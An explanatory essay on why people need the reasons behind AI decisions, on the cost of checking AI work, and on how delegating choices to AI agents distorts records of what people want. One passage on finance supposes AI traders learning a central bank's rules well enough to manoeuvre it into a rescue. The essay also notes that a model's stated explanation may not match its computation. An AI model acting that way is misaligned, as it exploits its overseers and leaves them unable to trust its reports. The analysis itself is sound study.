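Suppose researchers ran that study and found that, after five years, the towns that simply approved the AI's recommendations had excellent budgets that hardly anyone there could explain. Those councils could fairly ask what they had lost, since passengers on a punctual train gain little from knowing why it runs on time.

Most answers to this question depend on the AI sometimes being wrong, so they become weaker as AI systems improve. Others would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake.

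### What people can do with reasons

People who know why a decision was right can tell when it stops being right. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, gives the example of a trading system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so the system learned to hold them. When rates start to rise, it keeps holding them and loses money. Its record up to that point is excellent and gives no warning, but a manager who knows that the profits came from falling rates can step in as soon as rates turn, instead of waiting for the losses.

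Brunnermeier defines understanding with such changes in mind. Someone understands something, relative to a question, if learning more correct detail about how it works would not change their answer. The question has to specify which changes in the world the answer must hold under and how exact the answer must be. By this definition, doctors understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it even before they knew how it worked, because its effects are stable and it doesn't adapt to the people who take it. Learning the mechanism didn't change how they prescribed it.

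Reasons also help people correct errors, because the person affected by a decision often knows something that the decision-maker doesn't. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes software that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. For a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. Someone who learned that this answer had counted against them could easily correct it, but not if they learned only the result.

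People may want to contest what an official concluded from the facts, even when the facts are right. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who refuses a person's claim for benefits. Asked why, she explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how carefully she avoids bias. The claimant still doesn't know why the claim was refused. In their view, an agency does much the same if it uses an algorithm that nobody can interpret and explains only how the developers built it.

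Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that requiring reasons has practical benefits, such as helping outsiders detect bias. They also argue that a government owes people reasons out of respect, because someone who must obey without an explanation is treated as an object rather than a person who can think. This argument applies even if the decision was correct. The law only partly requires reasons. Officials in England and Wales have no general duty to give them, though courts increasingly expect them. US courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

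Sarid and Ben-Zvi also think the harm can accumulate. One person doesn't understand why the state refused them a visa, another doesn't understand why it considers them dangerous, and their friends and relatives hear about it. If enough agencies decide this way, people may come to feel that forces they could never understand govern their lives. The sociologist Max Weber thought that modern people, unlike their ancestors, believed they could find out how anything around them worked if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that this belief could fade. They don't predict that it will, and they accept that the benefits of more accurate and efficient services may often outweigh this danger.

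Finally, reasons let people check that a decision serves an aim they still have. The textbook chapter mentions a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach may apply this rule consistently, but anyone who asks for the reason will find that it does not help the team win. A good AI is unlikely to make that mistake, but it might serve a sensible aim that people no longer share, as the town's system may do when it minimises travel time. More accurate forecasts would not reveal this problem, because an AI can only decide "better" by some standard, and the council needs to check that standard.

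### Reasons as insurance

Some of these benefits can be put into numbers. A hypothetical AI decides 1,000 applications for a town's housing each year. Occasionally conditions change, for instance because a large factory closes, and the AI becomes right only 50 per cent of the time. The town's staff would be right 90 per cent of the time, so they take over as soon as somebody notices the drop in accuracy. Staff who know the AI's reasons, including how much weight it gives to a steady job at the factory, notice after 10 decisions, compared with 200 for staff who don't know them.

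Knowing the reasons therefore leads people to make 190 decisions that the AI would otherwise have made. Their accuracy on these is 40 percentage points higher than the AI's, so 76 more decisions are correct. If the chance of such a change is 10 per cent a year, knowing the reasons adds an average of 7.6 correct decisions a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the total, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

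| Assumption changed | Correct decisions saved per change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 7.6 |
| Staff who don't know the reasons notice after 50 decisions | 16 | 1.6 |
| Staff who don't know the reasons notice after 1,000 decisions | 396 | 39.6 |
| Staff are right only 60% of the time | 19 | 1.9 |
| The AI is still right 80% of the time after the change | 19 | 1.9 |
| The yearly chance of a change is 50% | 76 | 38 |

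Knowing the reasons helps much less if the staff have lost their own skill. They would notice the problem quickly but, deciding for themselves, would make nearly as many mistakes as the AI.

Keeping staff informed as insurance against changed conditions also leads to more wrong decisions in ordinary years. Suppose that in those years the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the staff 90 per cent, and that the staff can only keep up with the AI's reasons by deciding some applications themselves. Each application they decide means 0.05 fewer correct decisions on average, so after about 150 a year the loss exceeds the benefit. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 85. A better AI therefore makes this insurance harder to justify, unless the staff can learn the reasons without deciding as many applications, such as by reading a good record. False alarms also lead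 to more wrong decisions, because staff who wrongly believe that conditions have changed will take over from a system that was doing better than they can.

The example also assumes that mistakes take a long time to show. If the town found out at once whether each decision was right, it could count the mistakes, and nobody would need to know the reasons. An alarm that went off whenever four or more decisions in a batch of ten were wrong would catch the change in the first batch 83 per cent of the time. With an AI that is normally right 95 per cent of the time, it would give a false alarm only about once in ten years. Knowing the reasons is therefore most useful as insurance when the results of decisions appear late or never.

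### When demanding reasons makes decisions worse

People often can't explain their own best decisions. *Limits to Legibility*, an essay that warns against demanding too much explanation, illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One part of AlphaGo searched through possible sequences of moves, which anybody can follow on a board. The other was a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, that estimated how promising a position was. The network was the more important part, and nobody could put the reasons for its estimates into words. The essay compares it to human intuition, which it describes as a large part of mastery in any field.

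A programmer could make AlphaGo "explain" itself by displaying a few sequences of moves that agree with the network's judgement. These might convince a viewer, who would still have only a superficial idea of why the program made its move. Similarly, people sometimes reach a conclusion by intuition and then find an argument for it. Insisting on reasons will produce more such arguments and may also lead to worse decisions, just as a grandmaster who plays only the moves that are easiest to justify will play badly.

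Someone may even give up a sound judgement because its stated justification was weak. In the essay's example, a person doubts that an acquaintance would benefit from a popular method for organising tasks. When pressed for a reason, the person cites some studies, then drops the objection on hearing that they are unreliable. But the doubt came from having met about a hundred people like the acquaintance. The essay recommends giving that as the reason and adding how often such feelings have been right.

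This advice works well in familiar conditions. But the trading system also had an excellent record, and that record didn't show what would happen when interest rates rose. The essay itself concludes that society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, so its argument against a strict rule is compatible with asking officials to explain their decisions.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject the argument that it is unfair to expect more of a machine than of people, who can't describe how their own minds work. They say it confuses the causes of a decision with the reasons for it. Someone who can't digest milk may refuse a piece of cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. She can state this reason, and somebody can correct her. A description of her brain activity would explain the refusal in a different sense, but it would give nobody anything to argue with. The legal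 scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the textbook chapter quotes, goes further, arguing that institutions require reasons precisely because human minds are opaque and prone to error, and that nobody expects an accurate report of what went on inside them.

Officials can give false reasons, but other people have ways of finding out. When the US Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, it looked beyond the official record to determine why the commerce secretary had wanted the question.

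Sarid and Ben-Zvi were writing about algorithms that produce predictions without reasons. Modern language models readily give reasons for their recommendations, which makes them more like people, including in their faults. Brunnermeier points out that a model's explanation is another output and may not describe the computation that led to the answer. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the inputs, for instance by adding the second bridge, and checking whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. An explanation that passes many such tests is useful even if it leaves out most of what happened inside the system.

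Another objection is that people should oversee AI systems but don't need to understand them fully to do so. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) consider a regulator that oversees a lender. The lender wants to predict as accurately as possible who will repay a loan. The regulator wants accuracy too, but it also has another goal, such as reducing differences between ethnic groups. It can't fully understand a model with hundreds of variables. It could either require a simple formula with a few variables, which it would understand and control completely, or allow a complex model and set rules only for a simple summary of it.

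The most accurate score may differ from the one the regulator would ideally want. In the basic model, the regulator should allow complex scores if a few variables leave less of that difference unexplained than they leave of the ideal score itself. Suppose a simple formula would miss the regulator's ideal by 10 on some measure of error, but a complex score would miss it by only 3 once the regulator controlled a few variables. The regulator should then allow the complex score. If the difference were so large or complicated that the complex score missed by 12, the regulator should insist on the simple formula. Requiring a fully transparent rule is therefore inefficient when the difference is limited and the best rule is complex.

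Blattner and colleagues tested this with about 300,000 US credit records and 518 variables. With no oversight, the lender's complex model would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A simple, transparent formula reduced this gap by only 1 point and predicted repayment considerably worse. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator set rules for the variables that best summarised the complex model. It almost disappeared when the regulator instead set rules for the variables most closely related to group membership, and the predictions remained good. The transparent formula therefore did worse than these rules on both accuracy and equality. The data did not record ethnicity, so the researchers had to infer it from names and addresses, which weakens the test.

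This is strong evidence against insisting on simple rules, but people still need to know the reasons. The regulator succeeded because it knew what it was worried about and looked in the right place. A council that has forgotten what it wants from its budget wouldn't know which variables to examine, and a check designed for one problem can easily miss another. An applicant refused by the bank also still wouldn't know why.

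### What it costs to check

Finding out whether an AI's work is right takes time and expertise even when nobody asks for its reasons. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), this cost becomes the main limit on what people can safely delegate. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. Every task in the model has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power grows, and a cost to verify, which depends on people:

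cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the result is known ÷ expert's experience

The delay matters because an expert who approves something remains responsible until its effects are known. A programmer may learn of an error within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years. Experience makes the delay less of a problem, because experts can often foresee a result.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that an expert has a wage of 50 and experience of 10. A task with a delay of 4 costs 20 to verify, and one with a delay of 40 costs 200. If a check is worth at most 100 to the organisation, it will check only the first task. At the same wage, an expert with experience of 25 could check the second task for 80, but at a wage of 70 the check would cost 112, and the organisation would skip it. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could happen often, because the best experts'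 wages may rise faster than their efficiency.

The two costs divide work into four zones. The names in the table come from the paper, and the examples are invented.

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: a timetable in which no two trains collide | Runaway Risk Zone: the choice of which railway line to close |
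| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: the repair of an old signal box | Pure Tacit Zone: winning back the trust of a village that lost its train |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can cheaply do 80 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points. The amount of unchecked work may be larger than the gap. If AI can't cheaply do a fifth of the tasks that people can afford to check, then people can check only half of the 80 per cent that AI can do cheaply, which leaves 40 per cent of all tasks unchecked.

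None of this forces an organisation to stop delegating, because it benefits from the extra output while some of the damage from work that meets its targets but defeats its purpose falls on others, as it did among the ten firms. The gap also tends to widen. In the model, experience fades unless people keep practising, so if AI takes over half of their practice, they end up with half as much experience and checking costs twice as much. When experts correct an AI, they also produce data that developers use to train AI to replace them.

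Organisations could use one AI to check another, but Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems to share blind spots. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes. A checker that catches 90 per cent of them leaves 5. If the checker shares the first system's blind spots and catches only 40 per cent, it leaves 30, and the organisation may still believe that it has checked everything.

The model describes a real problem, but it doesn't estimate the gap's size or growth rate. It also assumes that verification is done mainly by people and that its speed depends mainly on them. Better tools can shorten the delay, as the paper acknowledges, and courts could make checks worthwhile by holding firms liable for their AI's mistakes. Auditing a small sample of decisions would also cost much less than checking them all, though it helps little if each result takes ten years to appear.

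Brunnermeier describes a case where checking is even harder because the AI responds to whoever is checking. Understanding is "asymmetric" if one side can predict how the other will react, while the other side's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. AI systems have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including everything central banks have published about their decisions, but people have no comparable guide to how an AI trader decides.

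Such an asymmetry could make financial markets less stable. When a price falls sharply, some traders usually buy because they think they know why it fell and expect it to recover. If AI trading has made the fall impossible to explain, they are less likely to buy, and the price falls further. AI traders might also learn a central bank's rules well enough to manoeuvre it into a rescue, which the bank would realise only afterwards. Property developers could exploit the town's budget system in a similar way. If they used AI to work out which traffic figures led it to fund new roads, they could supply those figures, and officials who knew only the system's good record would have no reason to be suspicious.

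Having a person approve every large trade would not solve the problem. People who have to approve too many trades stop reading them, and even a careful person learns little from a trade that nobody can explain. Brunnermeier notes that such approval would make someone liable without giving them control. He proposes simple, strict rules that are hard to exploit, and a separate, slower market where people can trade if the AI-driven one fails. The slower market would be somewhat less efficient in normal times, but it would preserve human expertise. All this concerns an extreme scenario that Brunnermeier calls speculative, and he expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

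### Can understanding follow the answer?

Mathematics is the strongest case for doing without reasons. A theorem stays true when circumstances change, nobody is denied a benefit because of it, and a computer can check every step of its proof. If mathematicians still want to understand a result they already know is correct, they must want something that checking doesn't provide.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean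 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes checks that confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Someone who read one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read the 17 million lines of the original proof and less than a month to read the 76,000 lines of the shorter one. Understanding either proof may take longer, since a person can follow every line and still miss the main idea. But mathematicians are much more likely to find that idea in the shorter proof.

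Experts have managed this with another proof. Earlier that month an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, as The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean certified that proof too, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have already gone through and understood it.

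An AI may not always decide better. Even when it does, people may need its reasons. Mathematicians, for example, want reasons because they help with the next problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician whom Brunnermeier cites, observes that AI has become better at producing and checking proofs than at explaining them and working them into textbooks and broader theories. He calls the result "proof indigestion". Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) discusses Tao's comparison of an AI's answer to a helicopter ride, which takes mathematicians to their destination without the journey. Working through the problem themselves, including the dead ends, would have taught them methods that work elsewhere and shown them how different fields are connected.

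Schliesser concludes that expert checkers will become more valuable, because somebody very skilled has to check answers at the frontier of research and the easy problems will be gone. This is now largely out of date for proofs in Lean, because a computer checks the proof and people only have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. The argument is still convincing for subjects in which no computer can settle whether an answer is right.

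Understanding also came later in Go. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. They later worked out why it was strong, and Brunnermeier cites research showing that human players went on to play better and more original games. The commentators could learn from the move because they were already experts and cared enough to study it. A town without planners has no experts to work out the reasons for an unusual budget.

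The town also can't use a proof checker like Lean to show that its budget is right. A computer could check that the shares add up to 100 per cent and that the plan is legal. But checking that the budget is right would require an exact statement of what makes a budget right, and the residents disagree about that. It would also require knowing what each possible budget would lead to, which depends on how people will travel for years to come. Even later, the town will see only the results of the budget it adopted, and residents will have to guess how the others would have turned out.

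Explanations can also come too late to be useful. Residents who want to argue against closing their railway line need the reasons before workers take up the track. Mathematicians can take their time understanding a theorem, because it will still be true in fifty years.

### When people want an AI to reason as they do

Some people may want more than an explanation. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many people want an AI that acts for them to reach its decisions roughly as they would with enough time and information. They asked 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AI systems, which they described as equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one used reasoning that could seem foreign to people, while the other reasoned like a thoughtful, well-informed person.

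About 87 per cent of participants could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the system with human-like reasoning, which is a low bar. When Keswani and colleagues asked about 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority preferred it in five, including advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of medical resources, bail and military targeting. Many participants didn't mind which system forecast the weather or scheduled their meetings. People cared most about the reasoning where a decision depends on values, which fits the difference between prediction and judgement.

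The survey also asked in more detail about self-driving cars and about choosing who receives a donated kidney. Most people considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide much as they would, and another quarter called this very desirable. When they ranked different versions, they put two easily understood systems with human-like reasoning at the top, followed by one with unfamiliar reasoning that they could easily understand and adjust. So they seem to have valued clear explanations as well as familiar ones.

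Keswani and colleagues call this a proof-of-concept study. The survey's wording may have favoured their view, since few people would turn down the reasoning of "a thoughtful, informed person". The survey also did not mention a disadvantage of human-like reasoning. An AI that thinks as its user does will tend to make the same mistakes, which an AI that thinks differently may catch.

Most importantly, the survey held accuracy equal, so it can't show how much accuracy people would give up for explanations. Researchers could use the housing example to ask people to choose between a system that gets 950 of 1,000 applications right and explains none of them, and one that gets 940 right and explains them all. Some applicants might accept ten more mistakes in return for reasons they could challenge. The ten people wrongly refused as a result might not, but nobody would know in advance who they were.

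## Why can delegation make it harder to see what people want?

Some housing applicants might accept a few more mistakes in return for being told the reasons for decisions, but the town would first have to find that out. Governments and companies often infer what people want from their purchases, votes and complaints, and from what they say when officials have to defend a decision. These records are evidence of what people want because people made the choices. If an AI makes or shapes the choices, the records may look the same but partly reflect the AI's influence.

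### Purchases, votes, complaints and public arguments

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two customers who ask their AI agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, but at current prices the same hotel suits both best. Both agents do their job perfectly, and the booking site records two identical sales. If money then becomes available for either soundproofing or better transport links, nobody can tell from the sales which of the two these customers would value.

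Gupta accepts that bookings people make themselves can be just as ambiguous. But people often leave other clues, such as asking for a room at the back, and an agent that handles everything may leave none. In a numerical example, one of two improvements is better than the other by 0.5 for one kind of customer and worse by 0.3 for another kind. If both kinds always make the same purchases, its average advantage over the other could be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, and observing more purchases would not narrow the range.

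Gupta also had two small OpenAI models make choices for invented customers, 4,800 in all, and tried to tell from the logs which of two future improvements would benefit the customers more. All 36 comparisons were inconclusive. A more competent agent would not have solved the problem, because the answer was still unclear with a program that always picked the best option. However, the method was very cautious, which may explain much of the uncertainty.

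Sales can also reflect an agent's biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that shopping agents favour products in certain positions on a page, and that a model update can shift market shares. A shop that loses sales after an update may wrongly conclude that tastes have changed. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that if everyone used an agent, market demand would be the sum of what the agents were willing to pay. Human demand varies with income, taste and experience. If many people used the same agent and told it little about themselves, the sales data would show less of that variation, even though people still differed as much as before.

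Votes can also become a less reliable sign of what people want. A voter who asks an AI which party suits them still casts the vote, but their choice depends partly on how the AI described the parties. If a million voters ask the same AI, a slight slant in its descriptions affects them all in the same direction, and nobody can find the slant by counting ballots.

Complaints are informative partly because they take effort. Someone who spends an evening writing to the council about a cancelled train probably minds a great deal. If an agent writes the letter in a second, the council can't tell who minds and who just left automatic complaints on. If the agent books a taxi instead, the council hears nothing. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) notes that agents make it easier to collect and organise people's experiences after a purchase, so they could also improve this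 kind of evidence. The council might get a fuller list of what went wrong but find it harder to tell how much each problem matters.

Officials also learn what people want when they have to defend a choice. A council that proposes to close a railway line must say why, and residents may answer that they use the line to reach the hospital, which ticket sales would not have shown. When the town's AI system moves money every quarter, nobody makes a proposal that residents could answer.

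Approvals are a poor substitute because, as in the town's third year, the record doesn't show how much thought went into them. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* describes a finance chief who clears a queue of 17 AI recommendations after midnight and changes only one.

### How half a town becomes 70 per cent

A town has a grant to spend on either rail or roads, and 1,000 residents vote through an app. Half of them prefer rail. The app's AI recommends rail to everyone, and 400 residents vote for it because they accept any recommendation, whatever they prefer. The other 600 vote as they wish, and if half of them prefer rail, it gets another 300 votes. The app records 700 votes for rail, or 70 per cent.

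The next year, a developer trains a new system on these votes to predict what residents want. It estimates that 70 per cent want rail, so it recommends rail again. About 70 per cent vote for rail, as predicted, and an audit would find the system's accuracy excellent. But the votes it was trained on reflected the previous system's advice, not the residents' own wishes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the general point that a system influencing people's preferences helps to produce the signals it is supposed to follow.

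The records would also hide a change of mind. The table shows the share of votes for rail when the AI always recommends it.

| Residents who prefer rail | Votes for rail if 20% accept any advice | If 40% do | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 30% | 44% | 58% | 72% |
| 10% | 28% | 46% | 64% |

If 40 per cent of residents accept any advice, rail keeps its majority until fewer than one resident in six prefers it. At 60 per cent, rail would win even if nobody preferred it.

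A council that knew the 40 per cent figure could subtract the 400 automatic votes and see that the other 600 were evenly split. But 700 votes for rail could also come from a town where 70 per cent want rail and everyone ignores the AI, and the council can't tell from the records alone which kind of town it governs. It could find out by giving no recommendation to a random group of residents. About half of that group would choose rail in the first town, and about 70 per cent in the second. This works only if the people who usually accept advice have a preference of their own.

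### When advice changes the cost of a choice

Recommendations can also distort the choices of people who think carefully about them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a designer who builds an algorithm and a decision-maker, such as a judge, who receives its advice. The designer and the decision-maker want the same results, and the decision-maker and the algorithm each have information the other lacks.

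The judge must either jail a defendant until trial or release them. Suppose jailing someone harmless does 1 unit of harm, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear does 3. The judge should release anyone whose risk is at most 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If the algorithm recommends jail, the judge may have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But the judge may also face an audit or a public outcry if they go against the advice and the defendant then commits a crime or fails to appear. If the judge counts this as 6 more units of harm, they will release only people whose risk is at most 1 / (1 + 3 + 6), or 10 per cent.

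A judge who still puts the risk at 15 per cent after considering the advice will now jail a person they would otherwise have released. Anyone who reads the decision as the judge's honest view will infer that the judge thought the risk was above 25 per cent. The judge's idea of a good outcome hasn't changed, but the decision reflects what the judge can safely do as well as what the judge thinks is right.

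McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow advice more when they have more to lose by going against it, and that their choices reveal less of what they privately know as a result. In some situations, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The same pattern could arise without audits if people treat the recommended action as a reference point and weigh losses relative to it more heavily than gains.

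*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright separates this effect from the effect of the algorithm's predictions, and finds the results consistent with judges being blamed less for mistakes when they follow the advice. Someone who studied only the decisions might have thought the judges had become more merciful.

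As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm sometimes give no recommendation, particularly when its recommendation would be uncertain. If withholding a recommendation does no harm in itself, some policy of this kind does at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone. Decisions made without advice would also be better evidence of what judges think. To learn about judges' views in general, though, a court would have to withhold advice at random, because the cases where an algorithm's recommendation is uncertain are not typical.

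### Showing an AI what one wants, or telling it

If choices made with an AI's advice are unreliable evidence of what people want, the obvious alternative is to ask them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works when people tell an AI what they want. They analysed results from 267 adults in the United States, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. For example, a pair might offer 30 dollars for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 45 dollars. Participants then wrote instructions, in their own words, for an AI that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and could earn more if the AI chose well.

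For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's 13 choices and another copy the participant's instructions. Each copy predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. The participants also chose from those pairs themselves, without knowing that anyone would compare their choices with the predictions.

| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
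|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Choices did better than instructions by a statistically clear but small margin, less than half a decision in 13. Compared with knowing nothing, though, instructions added 6 percentage points and choices added 9. Just two choices matched the written instructions, provided they came from difficult pairs or pairs designed to expose inconsistency.

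People seem to have trouble writing the instructions. Instructions that Claude wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's, and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, the main results held, but the instructions GPT wrote were no better than people's.

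Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions for 28 per cent, and the two did equally well for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage among people whose decisions broke the standard rules of economic theory. For example, someone might take a guaranteed 30 dollars over an 80 per cent chance of 45, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of 45 to a 25 per cent chance of 30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the preference should not change under the standard theory. People who do this may care about certainty itself, a preference that is easy to act on but hard to put into instructions.

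Participants also picked which of the two copies of the AI would make a further set of choices for them. Among those for whom one copy was more accurate, 56 per cent picked that copy, which is not clearly different from chance. Most people picked the copy they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from misjudging the copies rather than from carelessness.

The experiment favours choices over written instructions, because it counts a prediction as right if it matches a later choice. Someone who writes "avoid big risks" and then gambles may have written bad instructions, or may have gambled against their better judgement. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when instructions and choices conflict, it can be unclear what a person truly prefers. Agan et al. (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, registered an experiment on a related danger. Snap decisions tend to be more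 prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from quick clicks may attribute to its users a prejudice they don't consciously hold.

An AI that has both a person's choices and their instructions must decide which to trust when they conflict. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang link this to how the two companies train their models. How much a person's stated wishes count may therefore depend on which company's AI they use.

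The experiment suggests that surveys and other proposals that rely on asking should have people choose between concrete options instead of describing what they want. The town could show each resident a few pairs of budgets, with faster journeys in one budget and better-connected villages in the other. It would probably need more than two pairs, since a budget has many more features than a lottery. It also shouldn't assume that residents know which method represents them best.

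Another problem with written instructions is that some people are much better than others at writing them. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an AI to pursue one's aims "machine fluency" and reports that it varies significantly between people. If the town's AI worked from written statements, residents who wrote well would get more of what they wanted, and the totals would overstate how many people agreed with them.

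Each participant made all 13 choices without an AI's advice. People who delegate nearly everything make few such choices, so they provide little of the evidence that the method that worked best relies on. They may not have to make many, though, because a few good choices provide a lot of information.

### Preferences that form in the act of deciding

The voting example assumed that every resident had a preference that a better record could recover. Some of the 400 who accepted the AI's advice may have had none. They might have formed one if they had needed to decide, but no survey could have found a preference they had not yet formed.

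In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. A resident comparing two budgets would first judge each by separate standards, such as speed, fairness to the villages and quiet in the centre, and then work out how much of one is worth giving up for another. Only then would the resident have a preference to act on. An AI can carry out the last stage and leave that preference intact, but if it also does the second, it supplies a trade-off that the resident may never have considered.

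People sometimes can't rank their options. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. The person may be unable to rank the two, and may not regard them as equal either. If an AI has to return one option, the record will look like an ordinary preference, and an official who reads it won't know that the person couldn't rank the options.

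Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that deciding changes what people want. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their preference was weak or uncertain. People's answers also depend on how they are asked. They view a medical treatment more favorably if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when both figures describe the same results, and they may express different preferences when they choose between options than when they price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that measuring a preference helps to shape it.

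If so, the town's pairs of budgets would also help to form residents' views, as with the energy schemes, and different pairs might lead to different views. The same evidence raises the deeper worry about delegation. If people come to know what they want partly by choosing, those who stop choosing may have fewer definite wants, rather than hidden wants that the AI overlooks.

Neither paper tests this. Tan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than anyone's bare preferences. Kanwal and Tran want developers to limit how AI systems change people's preferences over time, for example by checking whether people later endorse the path they took. They recognise that satisfying users is not enough, because a system can do that by changing what users want.

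The loss may not be large, however. Preferences that people form by choosing aren't always wise, since people who come to like what they picked may only be justifying it to themselves. Many preferences, such as a ranking of forty kinds of toothpaste, aren't worth forming. People also learn from results as well as from decisions. A passenger can find out that they hate changing trains without having had a say in the timetable. But they experience only the timetable that the system chose, so they learn little about the rejected ones, which they would have had to consider if they had made the choice themselves.

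### Could AI carry richer preferences than a ballot?

The usual signals of what people want were never very good. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, a 2023 essay based on ideas developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins, Schneier points out that menus, diplomas and ballots all squeeze complicated wishes or abilities into a few categories. "Lossy" is a term from information theory for a channel that loses information. A diner can't discuss every meal with the chef, so the restaurant offers a few dozen dishes. A voter with views on many policies picks one of a handful of parties. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, but a ballot with four parties can express only four of them.

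Schneier suggests that AI could remove this limit. People might describe their political views in detail to an AI, which would then argue for specific policies on their behalf or vote for them on many issues. In the town, a resident could tell the AI that they want more rail only if the last train leaves after ten, a condition they could not express in a vote between rail and roads. This is a serious reply to the worry about delegation, because people who lack the time or confidence to attend a council meeting might be heard for the first time. Schneier calls the idea science fiction, warns about privacy, and insists that people must still deliberate instead of letting AI systems work out what to do.

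Ellis and Huang's results suggest that a detailed picture of what people want will often be incomplete if it comes from what they write. A picture based on past choices that an AI influenced may reflect the AI's advice, as in the vote on rail. The AI could also misunderstand the options. *Choice via AI* (2026) models this possibility and proposes testing whether an AI's choices from different sets of options fit the preferences of the person it represents. This test still requires some independent knowledge of what the person prefers.

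A richer record may also be easier for a seller to interpret than for the public. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for a consumer using a written description of the consumer's character and tastes. From the conversation alone, a seller could estimate how much the consumer would pay, and the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true amount. Alavi and Nozari argue that telling the agent to be discreet won't fix this, because the same description that helps it shop well also reveals what the consumer would pay. They propose changing how such systems are built, which would make the agent somewhat less able to tailor its choices.

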